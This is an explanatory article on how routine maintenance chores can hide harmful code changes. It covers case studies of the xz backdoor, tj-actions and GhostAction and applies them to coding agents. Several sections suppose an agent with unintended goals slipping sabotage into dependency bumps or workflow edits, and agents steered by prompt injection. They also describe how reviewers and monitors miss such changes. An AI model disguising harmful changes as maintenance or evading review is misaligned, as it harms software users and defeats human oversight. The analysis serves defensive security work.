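# Routine software maintenance as cover for harmful changes by coding agents

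## What are routine maintenance tasks, and why are they given to coding agents?

Software maintenance is the work that keeps existing programs running, such as updating the outside code they rely on, adjusting settings, repairing the tools that build and test them, and fixing small bugs. Developers often call these tasks chores. Most programs need them regularly, because the outside code keeps changing and researchers keep finding security holes in it. For years developers did chores by hand or left them to simple bots. Now they often give them to coding agents, which are AI systems such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot that read a project's code, edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction.

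Maintenance chores are dull, and people tend to look at dull work less closely than at new features. But some chores decide what code runs on other people's machines. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches victims through software or tools they already trust. For example, an attacker who gets malicious code into a popular library can reach everyone who installs it. A related worry with coding agents is the covert harmful change, which is a deliberately harmful change presented as ordinary work.

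### One dependency bump, from alert to merge

Almost every program uses packages of other people's code, called dependencies. For example, js-wacz, a tool for handling web archives, uses a package named glob to find files whose names match a pattern. Moving js-wacz to a newer version of glob is a dependency bump, one of the most ordinary tasks in software development.

Some dependency updates run on a schedule and others start with an alert. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, a bot named Dependabot watches for dependencies with known vulnerabilities. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts*, the bot sends an alert when a new vulnerability enters GitHub's advisory database, or when a project's dependencies change. The alert links to the affected file, describes the vulnerability and its severity, and gives a fixed version if one exists.

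The next step is a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. *Update from Hell* (2026), a paper on whether coding agents can cope with upgrades that break things, uses as its example a pull request from js-wacz in which Dependabot proposed upgrading glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The reviewer sees the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes.

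The bot's first batch of edits changed the project's dependency files. A JavaScript project normally has two, a manifest and a lock file. Developers use the manifest to list the packages they want and the versions they will accept. A program generates the lock file, which fixes the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. So one edited line in the manifest can come with hundreds of changed lines in the lock file, which are tedious to read because most are version numbers and checksums (fingerprints of the package files).

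Opening the pull request usually starts a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) workflow, which follows instructions in a file to build, test and release the software automatically. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes these files as containing the events that trigger a run, the jobs and their steps, the environments and the conditions. A workflow that publishes releases also needs access to secrets, such as the credential for uploading a new version, so even a small edit to its file can have large effects.

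During the run, the workflow may use a build specification, a file that defines how source code is turned into the program that users run. Few of those users will ever open it. Build tools such as Maven, Gradle and CMake use these files to handle dependencies, compilation, packaging and deployment (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026, *AI builds, We Analyze*).

If the tests pass, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) can approve and merge the change, but the tests often fail. Going from 8 to 10 crosses two major versions, and by convention a new major version may change how the package behaves. *Update from Hell* covers only merged pull requests in which people also had to make real changes to source code or tests, so the js-wacz update needed more than a new version number. Once the change is merged, the next release can deliver it to every user.

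### The chores in question

Six kinds of maintenance task come up again and again:

- Dependency bumps, like the one above, including the regenerated lock file.
- Configuration migrations, which move a project's settings to a new format or a new tool when the old one goes out of support.
- CI/CD edits: changing when a workflow runs, what it runs and what permissions it has.
- Build and release upkeep, such as compiler settings, packaging scripts and version numbers.
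- Test upkeep. When the program changes, its tests and the sample files they use have to change too.
- Small bug fixes, among them patches for flaws that a security scanner has flagged.

The categories of maintenance work overlap. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate update package versions and regenerate lock files, but *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) notes that they also change the outside components that CI/CD workflows use. A pull request titled as a dependency bump can therefore also change the CI/CD pipeline.

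### Why this work goes to agents, and how much of it has

The most obvious reason to give routine maintenance to coding agents is that it is tedious. Dependabot often opens new pull requests because new vulnerabilities appear often. In a beginner's guide to sorting these pull requests automatically, GitHub (2026) says that every developer has at some point been caught by an update that broke something.

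Rule-based bots have long handled the easy part of maintenance, and they still open many pull requests. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted 403,000 from Dependabot in 30 days, compared with about 89,000 from Copilot. But Dependabot only updates a dependency's version number. If the new version renames a function that the project calls in forty places, someone has to update each call.

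In April 2026 GitHub began letting users assign Dependabot alerts to Copilot, Claude or Codex, as its *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* explains. The agent reads the advisory, works out how the project uses the vulnerable package, opens a draft pull request with a fix, and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. Users can assign several agents to the same alert and compare their drafts. A version bump is still enough for many alerts, and the agents are meant for the rest. For example, if a dependency contains malware and has no patched version, an agent can go back to the last version known to be safe. The agent is then choosing which outside code to trust, and someone has to approve that choice when reviewing the draft.

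Developers now also give small security fixes to coding agents. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a feature that lets a developer assign a scanner's finding to Copilot. Copilot then writes a fix, reruns the scanner to check it, and opens a draft pull request, typically within two to four minutes.

The headline figures on how much work agents do cover all work, not just maintenance. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports on GitHub's annual survey of activity on its site, *Octoverse* (2026), puts the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft at 17 percent in March 2026 and above 40 percent in September. The September count was 110 million.

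The most useful comparison for maintenance itself is an older and much smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, by Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025). They collected pull requests from February to April 2025 whose descriptions said Claude Code had generated them. They matched these with pull requests the same developers had made without an agent in the same projects, which left 567 of each kind across 157 projects. They then sampled the merged ones, 213 from the agent and 221 from people, and labeled the purpose of each by hand.

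They report that maintenance and configuration made up 20.7 percent of the agent's pull requests and 21.2 percent of the human ones. It's easy to misread this as agents and people splitting the maintenance between them. Each figure is a share of that group's own merged sample, and each is the sum of three labels:

| Label | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Build configuration, including dependency updates | 10.8% | 3.6% |
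| CI/CD | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Chores, including dependency bumps and version increments | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| Sum | 20.7% | 21.2% |

The counts behind this are small, roughly 44 labels against 47. A pull request could carry several labels, and 39.9 percent of the agent's did, against 12.2 percent of the human ones, so the sums may count some pull requests twice. Dependency updates can fall under either the build label or the chore label, which makes the big differences in those two rows hard to interpret, so the sum is probably safer to use. The sum leaves out test changes (18.8 percent for the agent, 4.5 for people) and bug fixes (31.0 and 30.8), although both include work that counts as maintenance on the list above, so a fifth is, if anything, too low.

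Other studies point the same way. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used software to sort 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 Python projects by topic. Documentation came first, with dependency management and testing the next most frequent. Their explanation is that such work is repetitive and standardized, and that automated tests can often check the result, so developers are more willing to let go of it. Changes to licenses and to the handling of access tokens and usage limits were the rarest, perhaps because people want to keep those for themselves. CI/CD is a smaller slice. Ghaleb found that 2,383 of about 33,600 agent pull requests changed a CI/CD file, or 7 percent, close to the 6.1 percent that Watanabe and colleagues got from a different sample. Measured by files it looks smaller still: 7,817 of 711,923 file changes,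 about 1 percent. (The 3.25 percent in Ghaleb's abstract covers every file in the YAML format, and only a third of those were CI/CD files.)

If maintenance makes up about a fifth of the changes agents propose and about a fifth of those people propose, then agents' share of maintenance is about the same as their share of all proposed changes, which would have been some 40 percent by September 2026. This is a weak guess, because the figure of a fifth comes from one agent's work on public projects in early 2025, while GitHub's totals generally include private ones. Agent use is also uneven across projects. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) found that the median of 2,361 popular projects had only one or two agent pull requests in three months. Usually a single developer oversaw the agent's work.

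### Three ways a harmful change can arise

If an agent's dependency update turns out to have weakened a security check, there could be three quite different explanations.

The agent may have been pursuing a goal of its own. Training can leave an AI system with goals that its developers didn't intend, and an agent with such a goal might change code to serve it, then describe the change as maintenance.

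A harmful change may instead come from an outsider who steered the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted where an AI system will read it and written to make the system follow the outsider's instructions. During maintenance, an agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as release notes and bug reports. If that text steers the agent, the outsider intended the change, even if the agent had no harmful goal.

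A harmful change may also be an honest mistake, which is common in agents' work. GitHub warns that agents can produce incomplete patches or introduce new problems, and tells users to review every patch. Ghammam and Almukhtar ran a flaw detector over 945 build files that agents had changed and found new flaws in 66 of them. The most common was a loose version pattern that accepts the newest release of a dependency, which makes builds unpredictable. In five places, an agent had written a credential directly into the file. The study contains no evidence that any of these flaws were deliberate.

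A harmful change is covert only if someone intends the harm and wants it to go unnoticed, so only changes that stem from the agent's own goal or from prompt injection can be covert. A mistake can go unnoticed for years without anyone hiding it. Some cases fall in between, such as when an agent in good faith upgrades a project to a version that an attacker has already poisoned. The attack is deliberate, but the agent's part in it is a mistake, so questioning the agent's motives would not help an investigator.

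### What makes a chore good cover

Cover means the features of a task that make a harmful change within it less likely to be noticed. A task can provide cover whether or not the agent doing it has bad intentions. Four features matter most.

Pull requests from coding agents can go through very quickly, with little review. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a median review time of 3.92 hours for security-related agent pull requests and 0.11 hours, under seven minutes, for the others.

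A diff can also be hard to read even for someone who tries. Lock files are the standard example. Sample files for tests can be worse, because some are binary and the diff shows only that they changed.

Maintenance tasks also differ in reach, meaning how many machines the change affects once merged. Correcting a typo in a help page has no meaningful effect on anyone's computer, while editing a build specification or a release workflow can affect every user of the program. The xz backdoor of 2024 relied on this reach, traveling in the release files of a compression tool found on most Linux systems.

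The last feature is that routine maintenance provides an innocent explanation. "Update glob to 10.3.3" needs no justification, and if someone does spot a problem, a mistake during routine work is a believable excuse. Agents also write long explanations. In the sample that Watanabe and colleagues studied, the median description of an agent's pull request was 355 words, compared with 56 for a human's. They suggest that this could help reviewers, and it may well, but it also means that nearly everything an agent submits comes with a fluent explanation of why the change is fine, whether or not the explanation is true.

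How much these features help depends on the monitor, which is the person, rule or AI model that checks an agent's actions or proposed changes. A person can get tired while reading a long lock file. A rule works the same way on every line, but it can't judge whether an explanation makes sense. The bluntest rule makes a workflow or build specification a protected file, which an agent may not change for any reason without explicit human permission.

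## How did the xz backdoor use ordinary maintenance work?

Someone spent more than two years doing useful maintenance work on xz, an open-source project that provides tools and a library for compressing files. They then used the same kinds of work to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), xz was used by nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions that deliver open-source programs to users as packages. As far as anyone knows, no AI agent took part in the attack.

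The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which starts and stops services. The modified version loaded systemd's library, which loaded the one from xz, so whoever controlled xz could get code into OpenSSH. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

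### The maintainer and his helper

Lasse Collin helped design the xz file format in the 2000s and was still maintaining the project, unpaid, in 2021. On October 29 of that year, a newcomer using the name Jia Tan sent the mailing list a small patch that added a settings file for text editors. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) lists more patches that Jia Tan sent over the following months, which seem fine even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

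That April an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that patches took too long. In May another account, under the name Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens told him to pass some of the work on. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of December Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone else's approval.

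The complaints probably came from fake identities. Cox relays an observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in data breaches. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that some accounts' encryption keys were created within days of their first posts, though a user can also make a new key for an old account. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* leaves open the possibility that the complaints were a coincidence and that someone compromised an honest maintainer in early 2024. FreeBSD's imported copy of the project's list of authors attributes the backdoor to Jia Tan "and the team behind him".

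Most of Jia Tan's work was useful. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, sorted the changed lines by type and found more documentation and translation than source code. In 2023 Jia Tan did most of the project's maintenance, including work on its CI/CD workflows and build system. Only eight commits (saved sets of changes) were malicious, all from 2024. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits under the name, so roughly one in 86 was malicious. The true share is somewhat higher because the count includes copies of the same change on different branches. A random sample of 14 commits includes a corrected typo, updates to the Spanish translation and a reordering of CI jobs.

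Collin checked this work at the time. After the attack he reviewed it again, commit by commit, and published notes on the website of Tukaani, the umbrella project for xz. In them he mentions many things he had originally fixed, including a memory leak in a test, a copying error, and a change he disliked and reverted within days. These look like honest mistakes. A reviewer who has fixed many of a colleague's mistakes has little reason to suspect the next one is sabotage.

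### Chores that prepared the ground

In March 2023 Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz to change its contact address for xz, which would send its bug reports to Jia Tan. OSS-Fuzz does fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to find crashes. A reviewer saw a change of contact details for a project with a new co-maintainer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) notes that Collin approved the change himself.

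In June an account named Hans Jansen submitted patches to speed up xz by letting it choose the fastest version of a checksum function whenever a program started. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. The backdoor later used this mechanism to run its own code. Przymus and Durieux think the patches could still have been a genuine contribution. But Jansen did nothing else for xz, and returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

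The new mechanism clashed with one of the checks in OSS-Fuzz, so in July Jia Tan proposed disabling the mechanism during fuzz testing. A reviewer at Google could see a small settings change with a plausible technical reason. Lins and colleagues found that a bot had labeled the pull request "ready to merge" because the account had a history with xz and was one of its registered contacts. The request was approved quickly, helped by the change of address in March, which had looked like housekeeping. A Google engineer later explained that each project decides which of its parts to test.

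In January 2024 the xz web page moved to GitHub's hosting, apparently to make it easier to edit. Collin presumably set up the web address that pointed there. The move gave Jia Tan control of the page.

Each of these changes had a sensible explanation, and a stricter reviewer would probably have accepted them too. Even with hindsight, Cox writes that the fuzz-testing change "may well be innocuous on its own".

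### The test files and the release

Jia Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024, hidden in two of several new test files. A compression library needs sample files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. The new files were binary, so a reviewer could see their names and sizes but could not read them. There was also no source code to ask for. According to a note that had been in the folder since long before Jia Tan arrived, developers had made many of the test files by hand, and there was no better source code than the files themselves.

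*Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Kekäläinen, 2025), an audit by a Debian developer, suggests that another xz developer might have noticed test data being added without any test code. Collin's notes weaken that clue, because the project's test script automatically tries every file in the folder, so a new sample doesn't need new code.

The files did nothing on their own. They were activated by an altered build file, which Jia Tan put into the release archive for version 5.6.0 the next day. Packaging a release looks like clerical work. A maintainer bundles the source code, adds build files generated by standard tools, signs the result and uploads it. The altered file had the same name as a standard one and was among dozens of others. Jia Tan had already made the archives for five earlier versions, which Collin has since checked and found clean.

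Later that month, a change that looked like build maintenance weakened one of xz's defenses. The change was to the build's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. A stray character made the check fail every time, so the build always treated Landlock as missing. Collin had discussed the need for a fix, and the records list him as the committer. If he had spotted the character, he could reasonably have taken it for a typo. Nobody knows what the change was for, because it affected the xz command and not the library that OpenSSH loaded.

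In early March the new version began to set off errors in Valgrind, a tool that finds memory bugs. Jia Tan responded as a good maintainer would, with a series of bug fixes, some of them real. Jia Tan presented one as a fix for the Valgrind errors, but Cox calls it a misdirection. The actual fix was a new version of the two test files. Jia Tan said the old files contained random data and that using a fixed starting value would make them easier to recreate, which careful reviewers often ask for. Version 5.6.1 came out on March 9.

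### Half a second

The attacker still needed distributions to adopt the new version, and asking for an update is also routine. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer, and Jansen filed a request with Debian. Other unfamiliar accounts supported the Debian request, saying the new version would fix the Valgrind errors. When a Debian contributor objected to adding a whole new version this way, one of these accounts replied that fixing the bug mattered more than a policy debate. Debian adopted 5.6.1 on March 27.

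The attacker may have been in a hurry because a developer proposed on February 29 that systemd stop loading the xz library, a change that would apparently have defeated the attack.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by luck while looking into performance. He noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processing power, and measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new library, up from 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen the Valgrind errors that Jia Tan had been explaining away. He traced the delay to xz, warned the distributions privately on March 28, and went public on March 29.

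By then the bad versions were in pre-release editions of Debian and Fedora. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* also lists Kali Linux, openSUSE, Arch Linux and Homebrew among the places that distributed them. Version 9.4 of Red Hat's commercial distribution came out about a month later. Przymus and Durieux know of no case where anyone used the backdoor.

### What the public repository did not show

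Anyone could read the xz repository, where the version-control system Git records every change. But many distributions built xz from the release archive instead. In Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin points out that the test files are harmless without the trigger, and that the trigger was never in the repository. Someone who had read every commit would have seen part of the backdoor, hidden in unreadable test files, but not the file that activated it. Checking the archive's signature didn't help, because a signature shows who made an archive, and Jia Tan had made this one.

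Release archives often differ from repositories for good reasons. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that archives are older than Git and include ready-made manuals and build scripts so that people need fewer tools to build the program. Lins and colleagues found that, of about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository.

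According to one message on a Debian (2024) mailing list, throwing away the build file and generating a fresh one would have prevented the backdoor, while keeping the file and comparing the archive with the repository would have led someone to notice the difference. In another message, a packager wrote that he usually makes this comparison and had assumed that others had tools for it, but "apparently, this is not universal".

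The second option is hard because so much differs in a normal release. Kekäläinen's listing for version 5.8.1, a later, clean release, shows the archive adding more than 70,000 lines, 26,434 of them in a single generated script. A new build file would not have stood out, and clean versions of xz now include one with the same name. The only visible oddity was the version number in the file's first line, which was 30 when copies in other packages had 3 or 5. Kekäläinen concludes that the backdoor was "not detectable with reasonable effort".

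That seems right for a person reading the archive, but less so for software. The altered file differed from the standard one by only a few dozen lines. A program that compared every generated file with its standard copy could have picked out those lines, leaving a person very little to read.

Malka built xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then compared the two libraries. For the backdoored version, they were identical, because the backdoor activates only in builds for certain kinds of distribution, and NixOS, which Malka works on, isn't one of them. When he changed the build to meet one of the backdoor's conditions, the library from the archive grew by 48 kilobytes and the two no longer matched. So this comparison would have caught the attack, but only on a system the attacker was targeting, which means each distribution would have to run the test on its own builds. The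 method also needs builds that give the same result every time. xz met that requirement in all 17 snapshots of NixOS's package collection that Malka checked, but a few other basic packages did not.

### Too little support, or too few checks?

Some people see xz mainly as a failure to support a lone maintainer. Kekäläinen told Open Source Security (2025) that it was "mainly a failure of the upstream project" (xz itself, not the distributions) and that the remedy might be more support for such projects. Collin's emails from 2022 are strong evidence for this view. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers would have more time for peer review and be less likely to hand sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust.

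Jia Tan carried out the attack by helping Collin maintain xz. More help would have protected the project only if a second honest person had also been checking the releases. Collin once made such a check himself. Before version 5.4.5 came out, he noticed odd file permissions in Jia Tan's archive and asked about them. The answer was unconvincing, so he compared the archive with one he had built. He found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have turned up the altered build file, but it depended on one busy person having a reason to be suspicious.

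Others see a technical failure in how projects build and release software. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* names poor auditing of release archives as one factor that made the attack possible, and recommends archives that anyone can check by recreating them from the repository. The evidence for this view is that the trigger existed only in the archive, where few people looked.

The main objection is that the attacker would have adapted. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), the Debian developer Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the trigger there. Someone replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so they might have noticed it sooner. In *A backdoor in xz*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, mdeslaur (2024) went further and said that people spotted the code easily because the archive didn't match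 the repository. But Freund began investigating because logins were slow, so the mismatch can only have helped once he was looking. Another LWN reader made what seems to me the better point, that the attacker could have used the repository but chose not to, presumably because a commit is easier to see.

Building xz from its repository would have forced the attacker to put the trigger in a commit. That helps only if somebody reads the commit, and xz had essentially one person who did. This fix therefore works best in projects that already have enough reviewers. It also doesn't address the unreadable test files, which were already in the repository. Lins and colleagues suggest replacing such files with the instructions that generate them, which reviewers can read.

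Asking distributions to review more code would not solve much. Kekäläinen points out that a new release can change tens of thousands of lines, and that nobody will read that much every two months in case some of it is malicious. He also asked a language model whether anything in a comparison report looked malicious, and it found nothing. He doesn't say which model he used or whether the report covered the backdoored release, so this is weak evidence about what AI reviewers can do, especially current ones.

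### What carries over to coding agents

The biggest difference between Jia Tan and a coding agent is that the agent doesn't have to earn trust first. Jia Tan needed more than a year of work, and apparently a group of fake accounts, to get the access that made the attack possible. A developer who assigns an agent a chore gives it access to the code at once. But an agent that can only open draft pull requests has much less power than Jia Tan had, because it can't approve its own changes, sign a release or speak for the project. An agent that runs a project's whole release process would be much closer to Jia Tan's position.

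Przymus and Durieux worry that AI could make it easier for people to do what Jia Tan did. Jia Tan already seems to have used a grammar checker and automatic translation to find easy contributions, and language models could produce far more of them. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, as happens with Dependabot, so that nobody builds a reputation on work they didn't do.

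The hiding places carry over more directly to coding agents. A binary test file or a long generated build script is just as hard to review when an agent adds it. The OSS-Fuzz bot judged a change by who had sent it, and a rule that accepts pull requests without review because they come from an approved agent would have the same weakness.

A good track record also gave little protection. Five clean archives came before the first bad one, 5.6.0, so a monitor that checked less closely as the record grew would have checked that release least closely. A track record may protect even less with agents, because a prompt injection can make a normally reliable agent act against its user during a single task.

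## Which chores carried harmful changes in other supply-chain attacks?

The attacker behind xz gained permission to change the project by helping to maintain it. In most other cases the attacker stole access, usually by taking an access token, a string that works like a password and lets a program act for someone on GitHub. An attacker with a stolen token can often add a commit without anyone's approval, so a routine title only has to make the commit look too ordinary to open when someone scrolls through the project's history later.

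In the known cases, the harmful changes looked like dependency updates, edits to CI/CD workflows, and small fixes. This list is probably skewed because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

### Lock-file maintenance: tj-actions/changed-files

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running CI/CD workflows. Developers build workflows partly from ready-made components, called actions, that other people publish. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025.

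*tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), a notice to a security mailing list, dates the malicious commit to 16:57 UTC on March 14, 2025. The commit was titled "chore(deps): lock file maintenance", and its author appeared to be Renovate, an update bot that makes genuine commits of this kind.

The attacker then changed the action's tags. A tag is a label such as "v45" that points to one commit, and most workflows refer to an action by its tag. Esler counted 361 tags, all now pointing to the malicious commit. Workflows that used any of these tags, even those for old versions, got the attacker's code the next time they ran. The victims had no diff to review because nothing had changed in their own repositories.

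The code copied each workflow's secrets into the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the project is public. StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI/CD systems, found the attack the same day. Sharma (2025) reports in *Harden-Runner detection* that the company's monitoring tool flagged a connection to an address the workflow didn't normally contact. GitHub took the action down at about 14:00 UTC on March 15, some 21 hours after the commit, and restored it with clean versions eight hours later. In its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told users to replace every exposed secret.

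The figure of 23,000 is for repositories that used the action. Far fewer leaked secrets, so the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Most of the leaked secrets were GitHub tokens that expire within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*, though some were credentials for cloud services and package registries. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted workflow runs instead of repositories and found 1,104 in the period, 276 of them with signs of exploitation.

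Accounts differ on how the commit got in. Gil, Hahami and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 report in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker added it to a genuine pull request from Renovate, which the repository merged automatically. Renovate's maintainer disagreed in a Hacker News discussion, *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, saying that the attacker imitated the latest real Renovate commit and that the malicious one sat outside every branch of the project, so nobody merged it. The false name was there "just to obfuscate it a little", according to the maintainer.

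If Unit 42 is right, the weak point was a setting that let in a bot's updates without human review. In the maintainer's account, nobody decided to merge anything, so there was nobody to fool at that stage. The maintainer's account is more likely, because Sharma also concluded that the attacker made the commit outside the repository, and Unit 42 itself found commits outside any branch at other points in the same attack. However, the maintainer was writing partly from memory, after GitHub had taken the repository down, and had a reason to defend the bot. In both accounts, the attacker already had write access and the real bot didn't write the malicious code.

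GitHub marked the commit as unverified. Git lets whoever makes a commit enter any author name, but the real Renovate signs its commits, and this one had no valid signature. The maintainer admitted that most people don't look at the "unverified" mark.

Gil and colleagues traced the stolen token back through a chain of earlier thefts to an ordinary repair. In November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs, was having trouble with a CI/CD workflow and changed it to use a personal access token. Eight days later, the attacker sent SpotBugs a pull request that captured the token.

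In March 2025 the attacker used it to get into the main SpotBugs repository and steal the token of someone who also helped maintain reviewdog, a family of code-review tools. The tj-actions project used one of reviewdog's actions in its workflow. The attacker tampered with that action and so obtained a token for tj-actions.

The first target seems to have been Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attacker gained write access to one of its open-source projects less than two hours before the wider attack. A Coinbase maintainer removed the affected workflow after a security report, and the company told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage.

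The repair at SpotBugs was genuine maintenance, and it probably helped the attacker more than the lock-file title did. A reviewer would have seen a maintainer fixing a broken workflow. The remedy at tj-actions addressed the same weakness. SC Media reports that the project revoked the stolen token, gave the bot account a new password and a passkey, and reduced permissions.

### A new dependency and a false Dependabot

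The event-stream attack of 2018 began more like the xz attack, with an offer to help. Dominic Tarr had written event-stream, a JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week, but no longer used it. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to take over, Tarr agreed. In September 2018 the new maintainer released a version that used a small package called flatmap-stream. Adding a small package to get one extra function is not unusual, and flatmap-stream was harmless at that point.

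The harmful code came in a new version of flatmap-stream in early October. The event-stream manifest accepted newer versions of the package, so fresh installations included it without any further change to event-stream. The code targeted only a Bitcoin wallet called Copay, so it did nothing on the great majority of machines that downloaded it.

The code was discovered because it used an outdated encryption function, and developers began to see warnings about that function from tools that had no obvious reason to call it. A student, Ayrton Sparling, traced the code to flatmap-stream and reported it on November 20. Six days later npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, removed flatmap-stream and took control of event-stream. BitPay, the company behind Copay, released a clean version and told users to move their money to new wallets.

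The warning was a side effect of flaws in the malicious code, like the half-second delay that exposed the xz backdoor. A more careful attacker might have avoided it, so it would be risky to count on the next one making a similar mistake.

In July 2023 an attacker used access tokens stolen from repository owners to make commits under Dependabot's name in hundreds of GitHub repositories, some of them private. The commits had the title "fix". Each added a workflow that sent the project's secrets to the attacker, and many also altered JavaScript files to capture passwords that people typed into web forms.

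Checkmarx, a security company, found the commits when its scanners flagged them as unusual, and described the campaign that September. Many victims could not check how the attacker had used their tokens, because GitHub gave access logs only to enterprise customers. Checkmarx advised developers to use tokens with narrower permissions, so that a thief could do less with a stolen token.

Anyone who opened the diff could easily have spotted the fake Dependabot commits, because a bot that only updates versions wouldn't add a workflow or rewrite a login page. But developers are most used to skipping Dependabot's commits, and the imitation depended on that habit.

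### Workflow edits posing as security checks and housekeeping

The attacks that affected the most repositories in 2026 added or changed CI/CD workflows. In October, an attacker added a workflow called "Security Audit" or "GitHub Actions Security" to many projects. The workflow searched for exposed credentials, as a real security audit might, including ones that developers had deleted long before. It then sent those credentials and the project's CI/CD secrets to the attacker.

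The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes how the attacker used the accounts of two well-known developers on the same day. The attacker used the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine pyxel, to add the workflow to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, the attacker used the account of Henry Wu, the original author of an Uber database tool, to add it to 318 more in 16 minutes, or about one every three seconds. Each commit carried the developer's own name, and none looked especially strange by itself. But nobody reviews and improves the security of 318 projects that quickly, so the attack would have been much easier to detect by checking the account's overall activity than by checking each change.

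The security company Socket identified more than 500 accounts that had added the workflow to repositories since October 7. The Hacker News' report of Socket's findings puts the number of repositories in the tens of thousands, while the title of Socket's post, *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026), puts it in the hundreds. Both figures count repositories where the attacker planted the file and don't show how many lost secrets.

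The disguise was more than a year old by then. GitGuardian had uncovered the campaign's first wave in September 2025, after finding a suspicious workflow in a project called FastUUID, and named the campaign GhostAction. In that wave, the attackers reached 817 repositories belonging to 327 users and stole 3,325 secrets. Researchers posted warnings in 573 of the repositories and alerted the package registries. StepSecurity reports that nobody detected any malicious package releases afterward, although the attackers could have used some of the stolen tokens to publish them.

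The main fix was for owners to delete the workflow and replace every secret it could have reached. That stops a particular theft, but an attacker with new tokens can still use the same title again. GitGuardian counted another 772 public repositories between August 31 and September 30, 2026, just before the October wave. According to The Hacker News, the tokens most likely came from malware on developers' computers or from collections of leaked credentials.

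Other campaigns in 2026 chose duller titles:

- **Megalodon.** On May 18 an attacker made 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in just over six hours. The author names resembled those of bots, so that the commits looked like routine CI maintenance, according to VPNCentral's *Megalodon campaign hit 5,500 GitHub repos with malicious CI/CD workflows*, which draws on an analysis by the security company SafeDep.
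- **Gheist.** From September an attacker added workflows under the title "ci: sync config". McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, found more than 13,500 of the branches this created, from over 850 accounts. GitHub now holds suspicious workflows in public repositories for approval, and the public ones that McCarthy and Ramati checked never ran. The attack did succeed in private repositories, where the hold doesn't apply.
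- **wfx.** In November an attacker used "ci: refresh build cache" and "chore: add ci helper", among other titles. The attacker usually undid the change within a minute.

In the wfx campaign, the program that stole secrets ran in more than 1,800 repositories, according to Zorz (2026), *Check your GitHub repos*. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* also found more than 63,000 of the attacker's pull requests, titled "docs: dependency audit notes". The attacker used these only to test what each stolen token could do, so counting them as thefts would overstate the campaign.

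About 90 percent of the probes were still open two days into the campaign. Owners may have taken them for harmless routine changes, but many of the projects may be dormant, with nobody reviewing pull requests. StepSecurity advises owners to look for a gap in their workflow run numbers just after one of these commits, since that suggests someone has deleted a run.

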